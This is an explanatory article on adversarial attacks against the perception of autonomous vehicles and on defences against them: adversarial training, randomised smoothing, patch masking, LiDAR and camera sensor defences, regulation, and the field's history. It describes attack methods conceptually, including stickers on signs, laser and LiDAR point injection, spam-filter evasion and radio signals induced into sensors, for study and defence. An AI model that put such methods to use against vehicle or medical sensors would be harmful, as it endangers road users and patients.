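*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compares defences for software that finds objects in a whole scene, which is closer to what a car needs. Adaptive attacks greatly weakened many of them. One called SAC failed easily, while another called PAD held up. The paper attributes PAD's success partly to the large, complex model it uses to find the patch, which makes gradients hard to calculate. A third, DIFFender, seems to have benefited from its randomness. Neither explanation is very reassuring, because hard-to-calculate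 gradients and randomness also protected the defences of 2018 until somebody found a way round them.

According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the defences that have withstood adaptive attacks are adversarial training and methods with a mathematical guarantee, and both have serious limitations.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss on the training examples as small as possible. Adversarial training does the same after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each example:

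minimise over θ the average of [ max *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) over all δ in *S* ]

For each small batch of pictures, the training program uses projected gradient descent to find a damaging change δ to each picture, then adjusts θ so that the model does better on the altered pictures. If the search takes ten steps, each adjustment needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one, so training takes roughly eleven times as long.

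Adversarial training doesn't hide the gradient, and Athalye and colleagues found none of their warning signs of hidden gradients in Mądry and colleagues' tests. But the model learns to resist only the kind of change used in training, so training against faint changes to every pixel gives limited protection against other kinds, including very different ones such as stickers.

RobustBench, a public ranking, scores defended models with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking with ordinary ones. The table shows the most resistant model in each test. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

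| Test | Limit on the change | Accuracy under attack | Ordinary accuracy | Best undefended model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total (‖δ‖₂) | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 62.12% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The last column overstates the accuracy lost to the defence, because the best undefended models often use different and better designs. When Bunzel compared only models with identical designs, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points on average, depending on the test. Under Raff and colleagues' break-even formula, if all errors are equally harmful, lowering a model's accuracy from 95% to 91% is worthwhile only when attacks make up more than about 4% of all inputs. For a car's camera, an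 attack would have to do far more harm than an ordinary error to justify that loss.

All four records belong to the method described in *MeanSparse* (2024), which suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a network that has already had adversarial training. Its developers tested it against an adaptive attack designed to avoid the suppressed signals. This attack did more damage than the standard one, but the method still helped. However, the test used ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the networks that hold the records.

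The CIFAR-10 record at 8/255 rose from 47% in 2018 to 73.71% in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), though the two figures come from different attacks. The record may now be near a ceiling, as the 2024 paper estimated that even with unlimited computing power a network would still misclassify some of the altered pictures. People also failed on many of the pictures that the network got wrong. A change of 8/255 can evidently make a picture of only 32 × 32 pixels hard to recognise, so a perfect score may not be a sensible goal.

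### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on any particular attack. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. An attacker who changes the original picture shifts all the noisy copies by the same amount. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the new copies cover nearly the same range as the old ones, so most of the labels can't change.

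In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how large a shift the vote can withstand. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, where *p* is more than half, no change with a total size ‖δ‖₂ below

*r* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the result. The function Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations, and for 99% it gives 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and 99% of the votes, the guarantee covers changes up to 0.58.

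That is only about a third of the change made by turning a single pixel from black to white. Few people would notice if every value in a 224 × 224 pixel image shifted by 4/255, yet that is a change of 6.1. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* likewise notes that the guarantees typically cover only changes smaller than the ones people can't see. Stronger noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but hides detail that the classifier needs.

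The method is also slow. Showing with 99.9% confidence that the winning label's true share is above 99% takes about 690 noisy copies that all get the same label. At 20 frames a second, that is almost 14,000 classifications a second for a single sign.

A sticker far exceeds these limits. The patch in the earlier example, which shifts 7,500 values by 0.5 each, is a change of 43 by the same measure. Researchers have adapted smoothing to patches, but one such method guaranteed the correct label for only 14% of ImageNet pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 44.4%.

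### Guarantees from covering the patch

A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but it can't change the rest of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this limit to build a guarantee against patches by covering parts of the picture with blank squares, called masks. The defence works with any image classifier and doesn't require knowing where the patch is.

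Whatever the patch's position, at least one mask has to cover all of it. A mask that is only slightly larger than the patch may not be enough, because the patch could lie across the edges of two neighbouring masks. If the patch is *p* pixels wide and each mask starts *s* pixels after the last, the masks have to be at least

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

pixels wide. For example, a patch covering 2% of a 224 × 224 picture is 32 pixels wide. With six mask positions in each direction, *s* is 33, so the defence needs 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

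The software then follows three steps:

1. Classify the picture 36 times, each time with a different mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they don't, take each mask whose label differs from the majority, leave it in place and add every mask in turn as a second one. If all the resulting labels match the first mask's label, output it.
3. If no label passes this check, output the majority label.

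The guarantee applies to any picture that the classifier labels correctly under every possible pair of masks before the attack. If someone adds a patch to such a picture, one of the masks, M, covers the patch completely. The picture with M in place is then the same as it would be without an attack, so the classifier labels it correctly, and the labels in step 1 can't all be wrong. A wrong label can't pass step 2 either, because M is also one of the second masks and produces the correct label, which breaks the agreement. If the majority in step 1 is wrong, M's label is in the minority and passes step 2, because the patch stays covered whatever the second mask is, so the software outputs that label.

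Xiang and colleagues proved that their defence would correctly label 62.1% of ImageNet test pictures despite any square patch covering 2% of the picture, even if the attacker knew everything about the classifier and the defence. Accuracy on unaltered pictures was 83.9%. Four years later, *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, still treated it as the best defence of its kind.

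The 62.1% applies to a set of test pictures. In use, nobody knows the correct label, so a driver can't use the figure to judge whether the current frame is safe. *MRCert* (2026) presents a masking defence meant to guarantee recovery for a picture that already contains a patch.

The defence takes more computation when it is most needed. An ordinary picture usually takes 36 classifications, but each mask that gives a different result adds about 35 more, up to a total of 666 for all possible pairs of masks. At 20 frames a second, that is between 720 and about 13,000 classifications a second for each sign. Using fewer masks reduces the computation, but each mask must then be larger, which hides more of the picture.

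*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher guaranteed accuracy of 75.5% on the same ImageNet test, with one round of masking. The masks overlap so that each possible patch lies under exactly six of them. If the labels for the masked pictures disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the software outputs that label. The paper's theorems concern the placement of the masks rather than this final vote. An attacker can influence the labels of all the pictures in which the patch is still visible, and might make a wrong label appear six times too. One round does not necessarily need less computation, either. By the paper's formula, the settings for this test need 1,176 masks, more than the 666 classifications that two rounds with 36 masks need at worst.

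### Masks on traffic signs

Masking works badly on road signs unless the classifier has been trained with it. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 pictures of German signs in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. On a sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, that is a sticker about 12 centimetres across.

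With classifiers trained in the ordinary way, the defence could guarantee results for only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A mask near the edge of the sign did little harm, but one over the centre raised the smaller classifier's error rate to between 50% and 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same when their digits are covered, and none of the 651 speed-limit pictures had a guarantee.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures covered by pairs of masks, with extra training on masks over the centre. This raised the guaranteed share to between 53.5% and 60.0% and lowered the defended system's ordinary accuracy by at most 2.4 points. In a test with actual patches, the better classifier, after this training, was right 85.7% of the time with the defence. Without the training, it was right 74.6% of the time with the defence and 76.6% without it.

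The patches in that test targeted the undefended classifier, so an attacker who adapts to the defence might do better. Accuracy on these pictures under the best adaptive attack is somewhere between 60.0%, the guaranteed minimum, and 85.7%. But the guarantee covers only one square patch of limited size, not a poster over the whole sign or several separate stickers like the ones Eykholt and colleagues used. Xiang and colleagues do describe an extension to more than one patch. The classifiers were also given pictures of single signs, whereas a car must first find the sign in the street. Saxena and colleagues added all the patches digitally, so nobody has yet shown how well the defence works with a printed sticker and a moving camera.

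### Defences in the sensor and the driving software

None of these methods can restore a scene that the sensor did not record properly. The table covers defences that change the sensor or compare its data with something else. It draws on the attack studies in earlier sections.

| Defence | Attack it counters | Adaptive attack | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global shutter | Stripes from flickering lamps or lasers | None reported | None, but the sensor's design rules out stripes |
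| Random row order | The same stripes | None reported | Simulation |
| Infrared filter | Infrared patches on signs | Visible light gets past it | Already fitted to most colour cameras |
| Random LiDAR timing | False points in a chosen shape | Removal attack succeeded | Real sensors, moving car |
| LiDAR pulse fingerprint | False points and most removal | Faster pulses succeeded beyond 40 metres | Real sensors, moving car |
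| Check for impossible LiDAR points | False cars made of few points | Attacker limited to about 200 points | Recorded data |
| Tracking over time | Brief hiding attacks | Redesigned stickers succeeded | Simulated drives |
| Agreement between camera and LiDAR | Attacks on one sensor | Frustum attack and shaped objects succeeded | Recorded data, printed object |

The two LiDAR pulse defences have had the hardest trials, because researchers attacked real sensors with methods designed to defeat the defences. Both proved weaker than they first appeared. There is no record of similar trials for the camera defences against stripes. There are strong physical reasons to expect a global shutter to prevent stripes, but it would not stop other attacks. A light bright enough to saturate the sensor would still dazzle the camera, and a sticker would look the same.

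The check for impossible points works because laser pulses can't pass through a car. A real car therefore leaves a shadow in the point cloud, an area behind it with no points. A false car made of a few points has gaps, and the LiDAR still records the road behind it. In 2020, Sun and colleagues used this check to cut the average success rate of their own attack from about 80% to 5.5%. That result probably doesn't hold against attackers who can now inject thousands of points into the same older sensor, because the false echoes would replace most of the real ones from behind the false car and create a convincing shadow. *From Lab to Road* (2025), a later paper by the researchers who attacked a LiDAR at 60 km/h, studies detection as well.

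Checks over time can also help an attacker, since software that stores every sign it detects will store a false one too. Other checks can only raise an alarm, and the car still needs a way to respond. Xiang and colleagues criticise an earlier patch defence for this, because an attacker can set off the alarm and leave the system without an answer. A driver can take over, but an empty robotaxi may have to stop, which could be the attacker's aim.

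### What makers have to show

No major vehicle rule or standard prescribes a test with stickers, projected images or lasers. UN Regulation 155, which the European Union, Japan and others apply when they approve new types of vehicle, comes closest to requiring one. Under it, a maker must run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and carry out "appropriate and sufficient" tests of its protective measures. An annex lists threats to consider, including manipulation of the information a sensor collects, and gives the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The maker and the approval authority decide which tests are sufficient.

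Gao's master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, supported by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, argues that existing rules focus on the vehicle and its components and neglect threats from its surroundings. For example, an attacker can put a sticker on a sign without touching the car or its network, and every component still works as its maker intended.

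ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers who follow it write an argument that the AI components are safe enough, with evidence about training data, testing and monitoring after sale. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, and it sets no pass mark for resistance to attack.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, makers must address attacks including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't apply directly to cars that go through EU type approval. Those cars fall under vehicle law, but the European Commission must take the act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components.

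Article 15 does apply directly to some other perception systems, such as cameras that identify people by their faces at a distance. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists, including face identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and toys.

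NIST's report on adversarial machine learning, AI 100-2, defines the attacks and reviews possible defences, but it is voluntary and sets no test that manufacturers must pass. A regulator who wanted to require a physical test would first have to choose the attacks, distances, light levels and measure of success. Gupta and Passerone suggest that future research develop a common set of data, measures and procedures for testing vehicle vision.

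## Why these weaknesses were found only recently

People were deceiving sensors long before 2013, and researchers were evading trained models by 2004. The narrower discovery, from about 2013, is that image models accurate on ordinary pictures can fail after changes that people barely see.

### Deceived sensors and evaded filters

In July 1943, British bombers dropped bundles of foil strips on their way to Hamburg. Each strip was about half as long as the wavelength of the German radar, so it reflected strongly, and the operators couldn't pick out the aircraft among the echoes. Armed forces later added flares that draw heat-seeking missiles away from aircraft, and lasers that dazzle an enemy's eyes or cameras. *SoK: A Minimalist Approach to Formalizing Analog Sensor Security* (Yan, Shin and colleagues, 2020) also gives civilian examples, such as fake fingers for fingerprint readers and melamine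 in milk, which raises the nitrogen reading that testers use as a measure of protein.

People began attacking trained models once the models started blocking things they wanted to send. Spam filters were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and therefore the first targets, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). In *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, early researchers Biggio and Roli trace the first academic work to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, followed by Lowd and Meek in 2005.

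These studies attacked linear filters. Suppose a filter adds up a weight for each word and blocks any message with a total above zero. A message that scores 2.5 gets through if the spammer adds "meeting" (−1.6) and "attached" (−1.2), which bring the total to −0.3. The linear argument about images uses the same kind of sum, except that the attacker makes thousands of tiny changes instead of a few large ones.

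Dalvi and colleagues also retrained their spam filter on simulated attacks, an early method similar to adversarial training. Before 2010, other researchers tried to spread a filter's weights more evenly across words, so that a spammer would have to change more of them. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues questioned whether machine learning was suited to settings with an opponent, and divided the possible attacks into those made during training and those made afterwards.

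Spammers were altering images as well. In 2005 they started putting their messages inside pictures, and when filters began to extract the text, spammers obscured it with random noise. Biggio and Roli note that, ironically, the results resembled CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites used to keep spam programs out. Both relied on software being worse than people at reading distorted text. But the distortions were easy to see, and nobody had calculated them from a model.

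### Two discoveries from different starting points

By 2010, researchers knew that linear models were easy to evade, and many expected nonlinear ones to be harder. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov seemed to confirm this with a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files. Their most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it, which they attributed to the detector's nonlinearity. But Biggio and Roli explain that the attack was suited to linear models, so its failure showed little about how the detector would handle a stronger attack.

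The stronger attack appeared the same year in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. It looks for the altered file *x* that minimises

*g*(*x*) − λ · *p*(*x*), with *d*(*x*, *x*₀) no larger than a set limit

where *g* is the detector's score for "malicious", *x*₀ is the original file and *d* measures how much has changed. The term *p* estimates how common files like *x* are among harmless ones, and λ sets how much that counts. The search works much like the projected gradient descent that Mądry and colleagues used four years later.

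The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a PDF's structure. The attacker could only add keywords, because removing them might corrupt the file. When the detectors were set to wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, adding 5 to 10 keywords got almost any malicious file past a linear detector. An attacker who didn't have the detector did nearly as well by training a surrogate on just 100 files.

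Neural networks at first seemed much more resistant. Their scores hardly changed from one file to the next, so the gradient could not guide the search. Adding the term *p* steered the search towards harmless files, and many more malicious files then got past the networks. Uninformative gradients later made other weak defences look strong in the same way.

Biggio and colleagues also altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier read it as a 7. They limited the total change to the equivalent of turning about 20 of the 784 pixels from black to white. The altered digit looked only slightly like a 7 without the term *p*, and like a mixture of a 3 and a 7 with it. The digit classifier in the 2013 paper was linear, and only the PDF tests used nonlinear models, although Biggio and Roli later described this work as the first to produce adversarial examples on digits against nonlinear models.

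Szegedy and colleagues, who reported their altered photographs at the end of 2013, were trying to understand what deep networks learn, not to attack them, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a label. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the background or the object itself to change noticeably, and was surprised that the changes were almost invisible.

Goodfellow, a co-author of that paper, accepts this order of events in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), where he describes the two projects as concurrent and notes that Biggio's team published first. His earliest written record of Szegedy's finding is an e-mail from 2012. His account is more credible because it gives priority to the other team. The two sides disagree about who first observed transfer. Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues, while Biggio and Roli say the surrogates in the PDF experiment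 had already shown it.

### Explanations for the delay

According to Goodfellow, image models used to make too many mistakes for a strange one to attract attention. He writes that mistakes were "the rule, not the exception" until about 2013. *Breaking things is easy* (Papernot and Goodfellow, 2016) uses almost the same words. In an undated post, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow recalls that researchers were "more surprised when object recognition worked than when it didn't".

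These statements all come from one researcher and a colleague, but the dates support them. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, the correct label was missing from AlexNet's five best guesses for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Szegedy's finding was circulating the same year. Goodfellow notes that software has been able to solve text CAPTCHAs since 2013, which also fits. Before then, people expected distorted pictures to defeat computers.

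Low accuracy can't explain why the weakness went unreported for so long in programs that read handwritten digits. By 1998, neural networks misread fewer than one digit in 100, and digits were among the first images that both teams attacked. The weakness isn't limited to modern networks either. Goodfellow has made adversarial examples for every kind of model he tested, including simple older ones. Accurate but vulnerable digit readers therefore existed for about 15 years before anyone reported how small a change could fool them. Globerson and Roweis came close to finding the weakness in 2006, when they designed digit classifiers to withstand the loss of their most useful pixels, but deleting pixels is different from changing them slightly.

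A change in how models receive their input may also have helped researchers find these weaknesses. Older systems usually calculated hand-designed measurements from a picture, such as the directions of its edges, and gave the trained model only those. An attacker could work out which measurement to change but then had to find pixels that would produce it. Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that some of these calculations are hard to reverse. Deep networks usually take the raw data, as *Adversarial Examples: Attacks and Defenses for Deep Learning* (2017) points out, so an attacker can use the gradient to work out directly how to change the pixels. The timing fits the rise of deep networks, but no researcher appears to have named this as the reason for the delay, and the explanation doesn't apply to earlier digit readers that already worked on pixels.

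Standard tests were also poorly suited to finding these weaknesses. Researchers normally draw training and test examples independently from the same source, then report the average accuracy. An attacker can instead choose unusual inputs and repeat whichever one works, so the inputs are neither independent nor from the same source. Suppose a model misreads one picture in 100. It scores 99% on random pictures, but an attacker who finds one it misreads can submit that picture 1,000 times and cause 1,000 errors. Adding random noise to the test pictures would also have revealed little.

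Biggio and colleagues wrote in 2013 that classical performance tests can't reliably measure security, and Goodfellow made the same argument five years later. This explains why nobody came across the weakness by accident, but not why it was found when it was, because the standard test was the same before and after 2013. Both teams found the weakness by searching for harmful changes, which researchers could have done earlier.

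Security researchers worked separately from machine-learning researchers and had their own meetings, including a workshop on artificial intelligence and security that reached its tenth edition in 2017. *Adversarial Examples - A Complete Characterisation of the Phenomenon* (2018) criticises papers on deep networks for leaving out the earlier work. Biggio and Roli list ideas that deep-network researchers rediscovered, such as using a surrogate model to get past a defence that hides its gradient, and following projected gradients.

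This shows that people repeated work, but not that they started late. Before 2013, security researchers hadn't used gradients to get altered inputs past a finished nonlinear model either, although Biggio, Nelson and Laskov had used them in 2012 to poison a model's training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which builds on Biggio's attack, describes earlier evasion studies as limited to linear models and a few other simple kinds. Security and machine-learning researchers also weren't completely separate, since NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, hosted a workshop on the subject in 2007.

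Another possible reason is that people used to look at most camera pictures themselves. A faint perturbation would not have misled a guard watching a screen, so attackers had little to gain from one. Spam filters and fingerprint readers fit this explanation, since both made decisions without a person checking each one and both were attacked early. The explanation is plausible, but this evidence for it is indirect.

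Better tools explain the later experiments more convincingly than the original discovery. Software that calculates gradients automatically makes it much easier to attack a deep network, or to optimise a sticker over thousands of simulated views. Biggio and colleagues managed without it by working out the gradients by hand, and the formula for a small neural network takes one line. They based their method on a technique that Golland had published in 2002 for a different purpose.

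For driving, the tools mattered more. Researchers tested the dirty-road patch on OpenPilot and LiDAR attacks on Apollo and Autoware, three driving systems whose software became public between 2015 and 2017. The early studies that injected points to fool a detector all used the same LiDAR model, which a laboratory could buy. Without open software, nobody outside a car company could have run most of the closed-loop tests. It is less clear whether falling LiDAR prices determined the timing, because Petit and colleagues had already attacked a LiDAR and a car camera in 2015.

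### False signals in analogue sensors

Research on sensor hardware has different origins. Kevin Fu's Cambridge talk, *Protecting Analog Sensor Security*, traces it to work on inducing faults in chips and on side channels, the signals a device leaks while it computes. A turning point came in 2013 with *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues), which studied false signals sent by radio to microphones and heart devices.

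Any wire can act as an antenna. A microphone's signal is about a thousandth of a volt before amplification, so a faint radio wave can drown it out. Digital circuits are much harder to disturb, because a chip running at 2 volts treats everything above 1 volt as a one. The device records the sum of the true signal *s*(*t*) and the attacker's induced signal *m*(*t*), so when *m* is much larger, the recording is almost entirely the attacker's signal. An imperfect amplifier can turn the radio wave into audible speech by squaring it, as microphones do with ultrasound in DolphinAttack.

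Foo Kune and colleagues injected speech and music into microphones from one to two metres away. In one test in a silent room, they replaced one side of an internet call with a song (Medical Xpress, *Security risks found in sensors for heart devices, consumer electronics*, 2013). They also made an automated banking line respond to keys that nobody had pressed (Interference Technology, *New security risk affects sensors in cardiac devices consumer electronics*).

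In open air, false heartbeat signals stopped implantable heart devices from pacing, or made them deliver shocks, at similar distances. The range fell to less than 5 centimetres when the devices were in salt water, which imitates the body better. The sensor's weakness was real, but the danger to a patient is much smaller than the open-air range suggests.

Engineers had known about electromagnetic interference for decades. Foo Kune and colleagues cite earlier research on interference from lightning, electric trains and mobile phones, and on powerful transmitters meant to disable electronics. They found no work on weak signals sent deliberately to falsify a sensor's reading. Yongdae Kim, a member of the team, told Medical Xpress that military-grade equipment already had shields and filters that prevent this kind of interference. Designers had protected equipment they expected an enemy to attack,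 but many consumer devices lacked this protection.

Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019), in *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, find the same pattern across the field. Researchers first report a disturbance as a reliability problem, and others later cause it on purpose. Engineers knew that noise disrupted gyroscopes before Son and colleagues used sound to destabilise drones in 2015. A video showed that shouting in a data centre slowed its hard drives, and the first attack based on this effect was published ten years later. *Ghost Talk*, by Foo Kune's team, had a few precursors, including a 2009 attack on hardware random number generators, but Giechaskiel and Rasmussen credit the team with being the first to treat interference with medical devices as a security problem.

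The record suggests that engineers understood the physics of sensors but designed them to handle accidents rather than attacks. They built each part of a sensor on the assumption that its input was genuine, which Yan, Shin and colleagues call a "chain of blind trust".

### When the two lines of research met

The earliest documented link is in voice assistants. Machine-learning researchers had made sounds that people heard as gibberish but that speech recognisers registered as commands. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen list this work as an influence on DolphinAttack, which used inaudible commands in 2017. They infer influence mainly from citations, which show that the DolphinAttack team knew of the earlier work but not how much it shaped theirs.

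DolphinAttack targeted speech recognition, as adversarial machine-learning research had, but it did not mislead the recogniser, which correctly transcribed what the microphone recorded. In 2019, Cao and colleagues combined sensor attacks and adversarial machine learning more fully by optimising a laser attack on a LiDAR to mislead a neural network.

Surveys still treat attacks on sensors separately from physical adversarial examples. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) leaves out physical adversarial examples because they don't exploit a flaw in the sensor. L-HAWK, an attack published the same year, doesn't fit that division because it combines a printed patch with a laser.
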